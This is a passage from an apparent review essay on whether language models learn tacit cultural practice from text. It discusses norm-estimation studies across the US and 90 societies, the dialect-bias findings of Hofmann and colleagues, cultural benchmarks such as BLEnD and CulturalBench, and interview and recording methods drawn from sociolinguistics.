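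Irony adds a further difficulty because the same behavior can honor a norm or mock it. Elaine Chun's dissertation, *The Meaning of Mocking* (2007), and later article, *Speaking like Asian immigrants*, examine one example, a "foreign speaker" style at a Texas high school. The Korean American and Filipino American students who used it spoke fluent English. Their accommodating and mocking uses shared some linguistic features, and some cases fell between the two.

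Chun argues that listeners interpret speech that imitates others partly through their sense of what kind of activity is under way (the frame) and partly through their beliefs about the people being imitated. Zhou and colleagues add that when a speaker is quoting someone, one utterance can serve both purposes. Even a word-for-word transcript could leave a reader unsure whether the speaker was being considerate or cruel.

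Researchers have begun to test this sort of judgment directly. *The Mask of Civility* (2026) tested whether models could classify Chinese examples as polite, impolite or mock-polite.

Other rules are written down, but people may safely ignore them. *Correctness, confidence, and context* lists as tacit knowledge how closely people actually have to follow the rules of public behavior. A pedestrian at an empty crossing at midnight can look up the traffic law, but can't as easily find out whether anyone in that town would wait for the light. As with irony, the gap in the data is inferred, and the taarof results are a reason not to infer it from test scores alone.

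### Differences that have no name

Most datasets would count both the students Chun studied and the immigrants they imitated as "Asian American", although the students' speech was about the difference between generations. Zhou and colleagues give a similar example from research by the linguist Norma Mendoza-Denton. When one Latina high-school student spoke Spanish to another, the second told her that her Spanish "ain't all that". The two belonged to rival gangs, and both treated Spanish as a sign of being authentically Mexican, but an entry for "Latinas" would group them together.

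Some cultural differences follow named groups, such as generations, gangs or regions. Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen mention that tofu pudding is typically sweet in southern China and salty in the north, and a dataset could record this by adding a field for region. But many differences do not follow any named group. For example, English has no word for households where friends walk in and call hello from the hall, or for others on the same street where friends ring the bell and wait.

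Mined datasets have this gap because of how they are built. CANDLE keeps only sentences that name one of its listed groups, so it excludes contrasts between two unnamed groups. Benchmarks can also exclude such differences. AlKhamissi and colleagues criticize benchmark builders for treating countries as cultures and individual annotators as representatives of those cultures. Branco and colleagues require each question to have one answer that anyone raised in Portugal should know, which rules out anything on which the Portuguese differ.

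Researchers can find unnamed differences by measuring behavior first and looking for groups afterward. Zhou and colleagues similarly suggest deriving the categories from the data in cultural NLP.

### Knowledge that nobody has collected

Some knowledge is absent from datasets even though people talk about it freely. The villagers in Laos discuss "heavy" and "light" sounds in conversation, but in languages with little writing online. This gap is due to poor coverage rather than the exclusion that Zhou and colleagues describe, since dataset builders could apply their existing methods to such talk if they had it in a usable form.

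Coverage is also much easier to measure, since researchers can count languages and hours of recordings. The world has about 7,000 languages. *From text to talk* (Dingemanse and Liesenfeld, 2022) drew on recorded conversation in 63 languages, and *Building and curating conversational corpora for diversity-aware language science and technology* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2022) surveyed collections covering 67 languages and varieties. Language technology had at that time made little use even of the existing recordings, most of which come from efforts to document languages. Widening coverage mostly requires money, skilled transcribers and the speakers' consent. A larger web crawl would do little to capture talk that was never put online.

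Some cultural knowledge is missing because it is secret rather than tacit. Members of a religious society may discuss an initiation rite at length among themselves but have agreed never to describe it to outsiders. A researcher with the right contacts might obtain a description, but the members may well want the rite to stay out of the data.

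## The view that ordinary text already carries undiscussed practice

A condolence letter shows how somebody offers condolences, even if nobody has described the custom. Job applications, group chats and the dialogue in novels also show practice. Zhou and colleagues' exclusion argument applies to datasets whose entries restate what people say about customs. A language model trains on the letters and chats themselves, so it may learn customs that nobody has discussed.

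### How predicting text can teach an unstated custom

People rarely turn down an invitation with a bare "no". They usually begin with thanks or regret, and many go on to give an excuse or suggest another day. Suppose that 90 percent of written refusals open with thanks or regret and 10 percent open with "no". During pretraining, a model reads an invitation and assigns a probability to each way the reply might begin. Its loss on that reply is −log₂ of the probability it gave to what the person actually wrote. A model that gives each opening a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 1 bit. A model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 does better:

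−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

Training a language model to predict text moves it toward the habits in that text, such as refusing softly, even if no sentence recommends them. If some groups refuse more bluntly than others, the model can predict their refusals better by using cues about who is writing. The text doesn't have to name the groups, so a model could in principle learn differences that a dataset sorted by country doesn't record.

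Ordinary text also includes much of what dataset builders filter out. A web crawl may well keep a complaint about a man standing too close, which CANDLE would discard, and a novelist's sentence about a woman who left her shoes by the door.

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) connects this view to distributional theories dating back to the 1950s, which hold that meaning and social knowledge can emerge from which words occur together. Strong theories of embodied cognition imply instead that understanding social situations requires direct experience of them. Moderate versions accept that people can learn about social life from descriptions of other people's experience, which is roughly what a language model has. Castelle's (2022) suggestion that language models learn systems of signs well also fits the distributional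 view.

The argument applies only to practices that leave a pattern in text. It doesn't apply to the Pittsburgh vowel in "house", which ordinary spelling doesn't show, or to the length of a pause. Text can also misrepresent a practice. Characters in films often hang up without saying goodbye, so a model that learned about phone calls mainly from scripts would learn this screenwriting convention instead of how people usually end calls.

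### What models pick up from dialect

Dialect is a good test, because people often judge a speaker by an accent or a turn of phrase without saying so. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues showed models short texts in African American English and standard American English, and asked what the writer was like or what job the writer might have. The prompts did not mention race. The models associated the African American English texts with adjectives such as "lazy" and with less prestigious jobs. When the researchers asked directly about Black people, the models gave much more favorable answers.

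Hardly anyone writes that people who use a particular verb form are lazy, so the models probably did not copy the association from an explicit statement. They may have learned from ordinary writing which speakers use which forms, and combined this with racist remarks about those speakers, which are explicit and common. Learning from ordinary writing supports the distributional view, but the racist remarks are talk about a group, and the test cannot separate the two influences.

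The result shows that models can respond to something like Labov's markers, the forms that people react to but don't discuss. It also shows a drawback of learning from practice, since the practices in text include prejudice.

### Predicting what Americans find appropriate

The best-known evidence that models learn unwritten norms comes from Strimling and colleagues, who combined 37 behaviors with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. In January 2023, 555 people in the United States each rated 50 of the scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers later asked four models to estimate the average American rating for every scenario. They asked each model five times per scenario and averaged the answers.

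Strimling and colleagues scored people and models by mean absolute error, the average distance from the group's mean rating. A person who rated two scenarios 7 and 2, when the means were 6 and 4, would have errors of 1 and 2 and a score of 1.5. The table gives their results. The last column shows the models' scores after their ratings were rounded, because people could answer only in whole numbers.

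| Model | Mean absolute error | People it beat | People it beat with rounded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89 percent of the variation in the average ratings, and GPT-5's for 91 percent. These are impressive results for norms that mostly have no written rules. One of the scenarios is doing a jigsaw puzzle in an elevator, which probably very few people have written about. To rate it sensibly, a model has to combine what it has learned about puzzles with what it has learned about elevators.

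The comparison with individuals is less impressive than it sounds, because the models estimated an average while the people gave their own ratings. If half of a group rates a scenario 4 and the other half rates it 8, the mean is 6 and everyone has an error of 2, even if they could all have guessed the mean exactly. The contest was closer to being rigged against any one person, although the blog post *LLM knowledge of social norms* (2025) describes it as rigged in favor of humans because human opinion defines the right answers. Strimling and colleagues defend the comparison by arguing that people who rate appropriateness are mostly reporting what they take the shared norm to be.

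Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues largely removed this problem in a follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), by comparing six models with 320 people who also estimated the population average. The models still clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme answers, as if each behavior were either right or wrong, even though the task was to estimate an average.

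### Errors that the models share

The follow-up also found that different models make similar errors, whereas people's errors vary from person to person. Averaging many estimates therefore improved accuracy dramatically for people but only a little for models. Combining estimates from people and models worked best.

The size of the effect depends on how strongly the errors correlate. If *n* models have equally large errors and each pair of models has a correlation of *r*, the typical error of their average, compared with that of one model, is:

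√(r + (1 − r)/n)

In the 2025 research, the correlations between pairs of the four models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60 and averaged about 0.49. Averaging the four models would therefore reduce the typical error by only about 21 percent, compared with 50 percent if their errors were independent.

Some of the shared errors may reflect what text includes and leaves out. People gave kissing at the movies a mean rating of 4.57, but GPT-4.5 estimated 7.41, and the other three models also guessed too high. Strimling and colleagues suspect that books and films show plenty of romance at the cinema but little of the annoyance it causes people sitting behind the couple.

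All four models rated mumbling at the movies too low. GPT-4.5 estimated 1.27, compared with a human mean of 4.00. "Mumble" usually has negative associations, but speaking under one's breath may be the most considerate way to talk during a film. People do this without thinking much about it, so text plausibly underrepresents the practice.

Other errors may have more to do with wording. Three of the models rated reading in church much less acceptable than people did, perhaps because people had hymns and scripture in mind while the models rated it as if it meant reading a novel. GPT-4.5 rated waving to a friend in one's own room 3.02, while people rated it 7.72. GPT-5's estimate for the same scenario was only slightly too high, so that error was not a lasting gap in what models can learn from text.

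If the same practices were missing from every developer's data, their models would probably make similar errors. But similar training methods, or the same misreading of a short phrase, could also cause such errors.

### What the American results leave open

The researchers had already put every practice in the test into words. Belching, whistling and taking a selfie all have everyday names, and a behavior without a name would have been hard to include. The researchers did not ask the models how long to keep waving or how close to stand in the elevator. The results are good evidence that models can judge practices people seldom discuss, but little evidence about practices people struggle to describe.

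They also do not show how the models learned the norms. Web text contains many explicit complaints about phone calls on buses and eating at the movies, and also scenes in which people behave normally. A model could have learned most of the answers from either kind of text. Ratings given on request also don't measure conduct. *LLM knowledge of social norms* points out that a model can know a norm without being inclined to follow it.

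Finally, all the norms were American. The internet has an enormous amount of text by and about Americans, so the United States is probably one of the easiest countries for a model to learn about in this way.

### The same test in 90 societies

The same research group has since tested language models on other countries. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) used a survey in which 25,422 people from 90 societies rated 150 scenarios, each pairing one of 15 behaviors with one of 10 situations. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate the average rating in each society.

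A model can do fairly well within every society just by rating behaviors that are out of place almost anywhere, such as laughing at a funeral, as inappropriate. Eriksson and colleagues therefore checked how well the models captured differences between societies in each scenario separately. On average, the spread in the models' estimates was only 43 to 49 percent as large as the spread in the survey. Correcting for sampling noise raised this to between 47 and 54 percent.

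The models were also poor at identifying which societies were more permissive. The correlation between their estimates and the survey averaged 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 is perfect. It varied widely between behaviors, as GPT-5's results show. The last column gives the share of people who picked "vulgar" as their main objection, out of those who picked one of three moral concerns.

| Behavior | Correlation with the survey across societies | Share choosing "vulgar" |
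|---|---|---|
| Kissing on the mouth | 0.62 | 55% |
| Flirting | 0.58 | 46% |
| Cursing or swearing | 0.42 | 46% |
| Bargaining | 0.12 | 13% |
| Using a mobile phone | 0.12 | 8% |
| Reading the newspaper | 0.11 | 8% |
| Talking | 0.07 | 13% |

Eriksson and colleagues tentatively suggest that people discuss cultural differences over vulgar behavior more explicitly, which gives models more text about them to learn from. If so, the models learned mainly the differences that people talk about, which would seriously undermine the view that ordinary text makes up for missing discussion.

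The researchers controlled for how much societies disagree about each behavior, so that disagreement alone does not explain the pattern. But the suggestion rests on only 15 behaviors, and nobody counted how often each is discussed in text. Bargaining fits the suggestion poorly, because guidebooks often cover where to haggle, yet GPT-5 did badly on it. Perhaps the guidebooks did not help because the survey covered situations such as bargaining in a restaurant rather than at a market.

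The models may also contain more information than appeared in their English answers. When the researchers prompted them in the languages of 16 societies instead of English, the estimated differences between societies grew, closing 22 to 69 percent of the shortfall in spread, depending on the model. The correlations rose by only 0.04 to 0.12. Algeria and Saudi Arabia had used the same Arabic questionnaire, but no model recovered the difference between them in either language.

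When the prompt named no society, the models' ratings most resembled their own estimates for the United States in three cases out of four. Estimates were also more accurate for more developed societies, but most of that advantage disappeared after the researchers accounted for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied between scenarios.

The survey's samples were not nationally representative, and on average 70 percent of the participants in each society were students. However, asking GPT-5 specifically about students barely brought its answers closer to the survey results, so the high share of students probably does not explain much of the error.

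### Moral values in 48 nations

In *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, a separate team (Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern for moral values. They compared models' estimates for 48 nations with survey answers from 90,802 people. The models estimated the values of Western societies more accurately and stereotyped those of other populations, especially in the Middle East.

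*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey covering six values: care, equality, proportionality (fair reward for merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Participants rated statements about these values from 1 to 5. The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o to rate the same statements ten times each, as the average person in each country would. They also tested versions of Llama and Gemini.

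To score a country, they treated its six averages as a point in six-dimensional space and measured the distance to the model's estimate:

distance = √(d₁² + d₂² + … + d₆²)

Each *d* is the difference between the survey and the model on one value. The distances were largest for countries in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. The models tended to overestimate moral concern in countries such as the United States and Canada and underestimate it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia.

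The researchers then surveyed another 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language and prompted the models in the local languages. The models still underestimated the moral concerns of non-Western populations. The researchers found the same pattern using a different theory of morality and data from 63 countries. The models were older than those in the 90-society research, so newer ones may do better. But Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) found that a multilingual model's moral judgments matched survey data best for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic countries.

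This comparison relies on answers to a questionnaire about values, which are explicit statements, so it does not test tacit practice. The models got many of the answers wrong even though people could state them readily. One likely reason is the limited text from some countries. Mohammad Atari, who worked on the research, also points to the training that makes chatbots acceptable to their users. The results are a reason not to generalize from the American scenarios, but they are poor evidence that the missing knowledge is tacit.

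### Whether larger models recover what writers omit

More text might still help to fill in what writers leave out as obvious, because someone will have mentioned it or hinted at it. Researchers tested this with colors. The phrase "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana" because a green banana is worth remarking on.

For *The World of an Octopus* (2021), Paik, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues asked people to judge the colors of 521 common objects. Language models' answers matched the misleading color frequencies in text better than they matched people's judgments. Models also trained on images did better. A year later, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues tested much larger text models, which came far closer to people's judgments. Scale had therefore largely overcome the omission, at least for typical colors.

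One plausible explanation is that text often indicates the color of a banana indirectly. People compare a raincoat to a banana, list yellow foods for a child's party, or explain that the fruit turns yellow as it ripens. A small model may learn little beyond which words often appear next to each other, while a larger one can connect these scattered clues.

The results for pictures and captions were much less encouraging. Kamath and colleagues tested four skills that people seldom demonstrate in captions: judging where things are, counting them, understanding "not", and telling before from after. They compared 32 OpenCLIP models, which learn to match images with captions and differ in size and amount of training data. People got every question right, and the table shows how a small model and a much larger one did.

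| Skill | Estimated share of captions that use it | Small model | Much larger model | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 0.1% | 30.6% | 26.0% | 25.0% |
| Counting | 1.7% | 43.4% | 60.0% | 11.1% |
| Negation | 0.1% | 11.5% | 13.2% | 25.0% |
| Before and after | 0.2% | 58.5% | 59.0% | 50.0% |

Of the four skills, only counting, by far the most common in captions, improved much with scale. Even for counting, Kamath and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computing. On negation, the models did worse than guessing because they tended to ignore the word "not".

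Captions from other languages did not fill the gap either. A version of the small model that was also trained on captions translated into English scored slightly higher on negation but lower on the other three skills, with counting falling from 43.4 to 23.3 percent. Speakers of different languages notice different things in a picture, but they apparently leave out much the same relations.

Asking for the missing information worked better. Kamath and colleagues had people caption 100 photographs under different instructions. With the instructions from an existing dataset, 2 of the 100 captions used negation and 2 mentioned what came before or after. When the instructions asked for spatial language, counting, negation, and what came before or after, those numbers rose to 52 and 44. Requiring only longer captions roughly doubled the rate of spatial language and counting but produced no negation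 and no mention of before or after.

The researchers could not afford to train a large model on such captions, so they trained an existing model further on about 26,000 examples, 39 percent of which involved counting, to match the share their instructions had produced. The model's counting score rose from 49.8 to 54.4 percent, compared with 50.7 percent after training on the same amount of ordinary data. The gain is modest, and nobody ran the equivalent test for the other three skills.

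The claim that scale did not help has exceptions. A larger version of another model, LLaVA-1.5, scored 61.7 percent on spatial relations, compared with 37.6 percent for the smaller one. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a commercial model from 2024, reached 98.5 percent, but its developer has not disclosed the training data, so outsiders cannot tell whether scale or deliberately collected examples made the difference.

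Kamath and colleagues suggest that colors are easier to learn because the black of a pair of shoes looks much like the black of a horse, so a model that has learned the color from one can apply it to the other. "Before a game" and "before an exam" share no such visual feature, so a model needs many more examples to learn what "before" adds to a picture.

Together, these two lines of research suggest which cultural practices a larger model might pick up, although neither was about culture. A larger model should pick up the conventions of refusing an invitation, as with the banana, because people write refusals constantly and in many settings. It may be less likely to pick up the usual distance between two people talking, because writers seldom specify it, just as they seldom specify the position of a cat in a photograph.

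### How much cultural text reaches each stage of training

A practice in the pretraining text may also have little influence on the finished model if later training data contains hardly anything like it. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to tag cultural content in 5.6 million items from datasets for different stages of training. The tags included knowledge, preferences, social dynamics, bias, and general references such as food or holidays.

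| Stage | Dataset | Share tagged as cultural |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | CulturaX | 64.99% |
| Instruction data | Dolci Instruct | 12.06% |
| Preference data | UltraFeedback | 17.89% |
| Reasoning data | OpenThoughts | 0.76% |

The share falls sharply after pretraining, although it is higher in the preference data than in the instruction data. Much of the fall comes from a change in subject matter. Mathematics accounts for about 42 percent of the tagged instruction data and 89 percent of the reasoning data. But the share also falls within subjects. In the humanities and arts, it drops from 88 percent of the pretraining text to 49 percent of the instruction data and 36 percent of the preference data.

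Some of the drop may be an artifact of the method. Sahu and colleagues tagged whole documents from pretraining but only the users' prompts from later stages, and a long document is more likely to mention a holiday than a short prompt. They also limited English to about 12 percent of their CulturaX sample, so the 65 percent is not an estimate for a typical web crawl. The tagging was rough as well: the tagging model's agreement with the majority of human annotators on cultural content was 0.61 for Hindi but only 0.27 for English, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

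The tags' main limitation for studying undiscussed practice is that they detect explicit signals. A request to translate a sentence into Brazilian Portuguese received a cultural tag. A request for help with algebra that opens with an apology and two lines of thanks would probably be counted as having no cultural content, although it shows how somebody asks for a favor. When Sahu and colleagues tagged real conversations with chatbots, they first removed very short messages as noise, giving "hi" and "how are you" as examples, even though greetings are among the most familiar cultural practices.

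The funnel therefore shows how much talk about culture, and how many references to it, reach each stage. The amount of tacit practice could fall more steeply or hardly at all. Real users' prompts may contain a lot of it, while computer-generated reasoning problems presumably contain very little.

Sahu and colleagues also tested whether the tags could improve a small model. Further training on only the items with cultural tags barely changed its score on NormAd, a test of etiquette in 75 countries, and lowered its mathematics score by 5 points. Training another version on the full instruction data, with the tags added as labels, raised the NormAd score by 8 points compared with training on the same data without tags, but did not improve the score on BLEnD, the benchmark of everyday knowledge.

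The labels also identified the subject, task, language and location, so the gain may not have come from the cultural tags alone. But the texts were the same in both cases, so at least some of what the model needed to judge etiquette was already in its training data, and the labels helped the model use it.

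## The view that missing practice must be asked about or recorded

No model can learn a custom from text that neither mentions nor shows it, however much text there is. Researchers can instead ask members of the group about the custom or record them following it. Both methods capture practices that a web crawl misses, but answers give only people's descriptions of what they do, and viewers may not understand what a recording shows.

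### Asking about norms that few people debate

The best case for asking is the 90-society survey that researchers later used to test language models. Large international surveys had long covered contested issues such as abortion and homosexuality. For *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025), Kimmo Eriksson and a network of local researchers asked about what they call "unwritten rules", such as those on eating on a bus or talking in a library. They did not check how often people discuss these rules, but people presumably argue about reading a newspaper in the park much less than about abortion.

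Each participant rated a random selection of combinations of behavior and situation from 1 (extremely inappropriate) to 6 (extremely appropriate), without having to state a rule. On average, about 54 people in a society rated each combination. The average ratings can show how much more acceptable flirting is at a party than on a bus, even if nobody in that society has ever put the difference into words.

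Eriksson's team could also compare people's judgments with what they said mattered to them. Some participants chose the main objection someone might have to a behavior, such as that it was vulgar, inconsiderate or senseless. The researchers then calculated how steeply each society's ratings fell as the share of people choosing an objection rose, which indicates how much weight that objection carries there. Separately, participants said how relevant each concern was to them. If people had perfect insight into their judgments, the societies that said they cared most about vulgarity would also lower their ratings the most for vulgar behavior.

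Across 71 societies, the two measures correlated at 0.84 for inconsiderate behavior, 0.37 for vulgarity and 0.25 for senselessness. The researchers call the measures broadly consistent, but that seems too strong for vulgarity and senselessness. Some of the mismatch may be noise, but it suggests that a list of people's stated reasons would leave out part of what guides their ratings.

Researchers can also repeat a survey to pick up cultural changes that a fixed dataset would miss. Twelve of the 15 behaviors had appeared in a survey from 2000 to 2003, and the main comparison covered 22 societies. Crying had become more acceptable in all 22, listening to music on headphones in 21, and arguing in only three.

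The method has gaps too. All ten situations and most of the behaviors came from the earlier survey. Local researchers could object to an item that made no sense in their society, but a behavior that matters in only one society was unlikely to be included. Ethics reviews also removed questions about kissing from the Saudi version and about kissing and flirting from the Kuwaiti version, so the survey did not cover some of the norms that people in those countries guard most closely. Only about 15,600 of the 25,422 participants passed an attention check, although the main results held when the others were excluded.

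### Questions written by local contributors

Some benchmark builders ask local people for the questions as well as the answers. Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *BLEnD*, wanted to cover mundane facts that websites rarely record, such as what people usually keep in their backyards. At least two native contributors per country or region wrote 10 to 15 questions on each of six topics, including food, family and work. After removing duplicates and questions that could apply to only one country, the team put the remaining 500 to people in 16 countries and regions.

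For each place, five people answered each question, and each gave up to three short answers. They had to be native speakers who had lived there for more than half their lives, though the team could not fully meet this condition for North Korea. If someone did not know the answer, the team usually looked for another respondent. BLEnD contains 52,557 question-and-answer pairs. Of these, 8,000 are the 500 questions asked about each of 16 places, and the rest are translations and multiple-choice versions.

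On average, the most popular answer to a question received 3.16 of the five votes, so respondents often disagreed. That matters for the multiple-choice version, in which the most popular answer counts as the correct one. Suppose that 60 percent of a country would give one answer and 40 percent another. The chance that the minority answer wins among five random respondents is:

10 × 0.6² × 0.4³ + 5 × 0.6 × 0.4⁴ + 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.32

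If the split is 90 to 10, the chance falls below 1 percent. Five respondents are therefore enough to identify habits that nearly everyone shares, including most of those that people find too obvious to mention, but they are a poor guide where a country is divided.

*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended the collection to 33 language-place pairs, such as Irish in Ireland and Tamil in Sri Lanka. The new respondents could not consult search engines or language models, and they could mark a question as irrelevant to their culture, as a Bulgarian might when asked about the Mid-Autumn Festival. But they only answered questions translated or adapted from the old ones, so Basque and Irish speakers, for example, had no chance to suggest topics that the original contributors had missed.

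For *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) gave contributors more freedom, asking them to think of situations from personal experience, such as Singaporeans leaving a packet of tissues on a seat to reserve it. A language model turned each idea into a question with four options, which the contributor could edit. Contributors then tried the question on another AI system and revised it to make it harder. The researchers kept over 3,000 of the more than 3,600 questions and showed each to five people from the region concerned. The final benchmark contains the 1,696 questions with at least one answer on which four of the five agreed.

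| Resource | Coverage | Source of the questions | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEnD | 16 countries and regions | Native speakers, with 500 questions kept | Five people for each question and place |
| SemEval-2026 Task 7 | 33 pairs of a language and a place | BLEnD, translated or adapted | At least five people for each newly added pair |
| CulturalBench | 45 countries and regions | Contributors' own experiences, with 1,696 questions kept | Five checkers, at least four of whom had to agree |

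CulturalBench's agreement rule removed more than 40 percent of the questions that reached the checkers. The rule removes mistakes, but also practices on which members of a culture differ. Contributors still tended to think first of what their country is known for. Food accounted for 14 of the Italian questions (39 percent), and religion was the most prominent topic in the Israeli ones. The tissue packet is a good example of what the method can record, though Singaporeans do talk about it.

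Other projects have found that local people can add a lot. For *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models*, contributors in nine countries supplied about 200 items that databases and language models had missed for each of three subjects (cuisine, clothing, and holidays and festivals). Because these subjects consist largely of things with names, the result is strong evidence that asking fills holes in the written record, but weaker evidence that it reaches habits people never discuss. *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI* (2026) makes a broader claim for asking, recommending work with communities to capture "offline" knowledge such as very local customs and social norms.

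*CulturALL* (2026) tries to capture "unwritten social cues". Annotators contribute situations from their own lives, and an example in one language often gives a speaker of another language an idea. But the project also rewrites items from older datasets and collects posts from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, which brings back the selection that using personal experience was supposed to avoid.

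### What an interview produces

In the early 1970s the anthropologist Charles Briggs, then 19, went to interview George and Silvianita López at their home in Córdova, a village in northern New Mexico. The couple were well-known woodcarvers and had asked him to write a book that told their side of the story. He brought a borrowed cassette recorder and a list of 12 questions. Briggs describes the visit in *Decolonizing knowledge production in and through interview research* (2025), a conversation with Judith Eckert and Georgios Coussios. He first asked how Mr. López had begun carving. López looked at the ceiling and said, "Oh, well, who knows!" Briggs then asked how López's father had begun, and got the same answer. He asked no more of his questions and spent the next few days in the kitchen, rather despondent, watching the couple carve.

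The couple had no difficulty talking about carving. In conversation, before anyone produced a list of questions, they had told Briggs that tourists and collectors saw their work as a sign of primitive religiosity, and that they were in effect making small wooden models of their customers' racist stereotypes. They had also explained that the income let them stay in their village instead of working as maids and janitors at the Los Alamos laboratory.

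From such failures, Briggs (1986) concluded in *Learning How to Ask* that researchers wrongly treat the interview as a neutral way of extracting information, when it is a social event with its own rules about who may ask what and how people should reply. One chapter, *Interview techniques vis-à-vis native metacommunicative repertoires*, explains why interviews appeal to researchers. In ordinary life, what a person gets to hear may depend on their age, sex, kinship or closeness to the speaker. An interview seems to let a researcher bypass these restrictions, but local rules of conversation still affect it. The book's foreword extends the criticism to people who study only their own culture, and adds that researchers seldom report their interviewing errors.

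Builders of cultural datasets face the objection that asking people about practice produces more talk about it. For example, a BLEnD question about a common snack for preschool children "in your country" invites a generalization about a group, much like those in mined datasets. Respondents also know that a researcher is collecting facts about a culture, so they may give the answer that seems most representative instead of describing what their own family eats.

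Some knowledge may also go unmentioned because the interview takes place away from the work. *How to Analyse Interviews* (2026) gives the examples of train coordination and air traffic control, where people rely on common sense specific to the work. A controller interviewed in a quiet office may have no reason to mention it.

### What a precise question can draw out

A good question can still get people to report what they would never volunteer. Contributors to BLEnD were encouraged to write questions such as when people in a region typically have dinner, with the answer as a time on a 24-hour clock. Few people have a reason to mention when they eat, but almost anyone can answer if asked. Thematization, or picking out the thing to talk about, is already done in the question, so the respondent only has to supply a value. Similarly, Kamath and colleagues found that captions mentioned absent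 objects far more often once the instructions asked for them.

Precise records also remove the need for a comparison. A traveler who writes that people in some country eat late means later than at home, whereas a record that they eat at 21:30 is useful to a reader from anywhere.

Somebody has to think of the question before it can be asked. Reusing questions across countries helps with this, although it also produced the absurd question about Thanksgiving dinner in China. A question that occurs to a Korean parent may reveal something about Ethiopian schoolchildren that no Ethiopian would have thought worth mentioning. Contact with a foreigner works in the same way but takes more effort.

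Precise answers can still be wrong, as when Dennis C. answered a clear question about Pittsburgh speech by attributing his own vowel to other people. Questions about one's own recent conduct are probably safer than questions about a whole country, because people can answer "When did you eat yesterday?" from memory but have to generalize to answer "When do people here eat?" Researchers who interview skilled workers have developed this idea into the critical decision method, in which the interviewer asks a firefighter or a nurse to recount one difficult incident, then goes back through it to find out what the person noticed at each point. Spangher and colleagues suggest adapting interviews to tacit knowledge in this way.

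Ratings of particular cases can reveal even more, because people can judge a case without knowing why they judge it that way. Such ratings alone gave a fairly detailed picture of the norms of Eriksson's participants. Briggs's objection applies here too, since rating behavior on a bus is different from behaving on one, but it applies less strongly because nobody had to put the norm into words.

### Recording what people do

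Asking people what they do fails when they do not know. Researchers timed video recordings to find out how many milliseconds speakers of Danish or Japanese usually wait before answering a question, which the speakers could not have reported in a questionnaire.

Zhou and colleagues recommend that cultural NLP study sequences in which people suggest a piece of cultural knowledge and then take it up or dispute it, and that it keep the setting along with the words. As an example to follow, they point to the STAC corpus, a collection of chat among players of an online board game that also records the state of the game and each player's moves. A message such as "anyone want to swap?" conveys little on its own, but the game record lets a reader see what the player had and needed, and whether the others had reason to be suspicious.

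Comment threads are a cheaper source of the same kind of evidence. On Reddit, users can vote on each other's remarks and display a "flair", a short label beside their name that shows an affiliation. If a remark about how to behave at a wedding gets many votes from one group of users and none from another, the votes are evidence about both groups. These reactions are a form of practice, even though the comment itself may be explicit talk about a custom.

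Audio adds timing and tone of voice, and video adds gesture, gaze and dress. Zhou and colleagues note that clothes and make-up also carry social meaning, and that systems might learn this meaning better from several of these channels together. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) concludes from recent research that culture is spread across images, objects, emotions and social interaction as well as standard written text.

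### An argument over speaking Spanish

An exchange between two students in Mendoza-Denton's work shows how much depends on the setting. Lupe asked Patricia in Spanish what she was looking at. Patricia made a dismissive noise and answered in English, telling Lupe not to "EVEN" speak Spanish to her and that Lupe's Spanish "ain't all that".

| What an observer has | What the observer can tell |
|---|---|
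| The words | One student asks a hostile question, and the other insults her Spanish |
| The sound | Patricia is scornful and stresses "even" |
| The picture | How the two are standing, and how they have done their make-up |
| Knowledge of the school | They belong to rival gangs, and speaking Spanish is a way of claiming to be Mexican |

Someone with only the words might conclude that Lupe makes grammatical mistakes. Zhou and colleagues explain that the rest of the evidence makes it clear that Patricia has heard the question as a claim to be authentically Mexican and is rejecting it. Yet by fighting over who has the right to speak Spanish, both students reinforce the idea that Spanish is what makes someone Mexican.

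Neither Lupe nor Patricia says so. Patricia's remark is strictly metapragmatic, because it comments on how Lupe speaks, but she doesn't say why Lupe's way of speaking matters. A program that extracts general claims would get nothing from it. A questionnaire might not have done much better. If asked whether Spanish is important to being Mexican, both women could have answered yes, and the researcher would have missed that each used it against the other.

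The last row of the table did not come from the recording, though. A camera would have captured the make-up, but only someone who had spent time with these students would know what it meant at their school and which of them belonged to which gang. This kind of context has to come from someone who knows the group and can put that knowledge into words.

### How description returns with the labels

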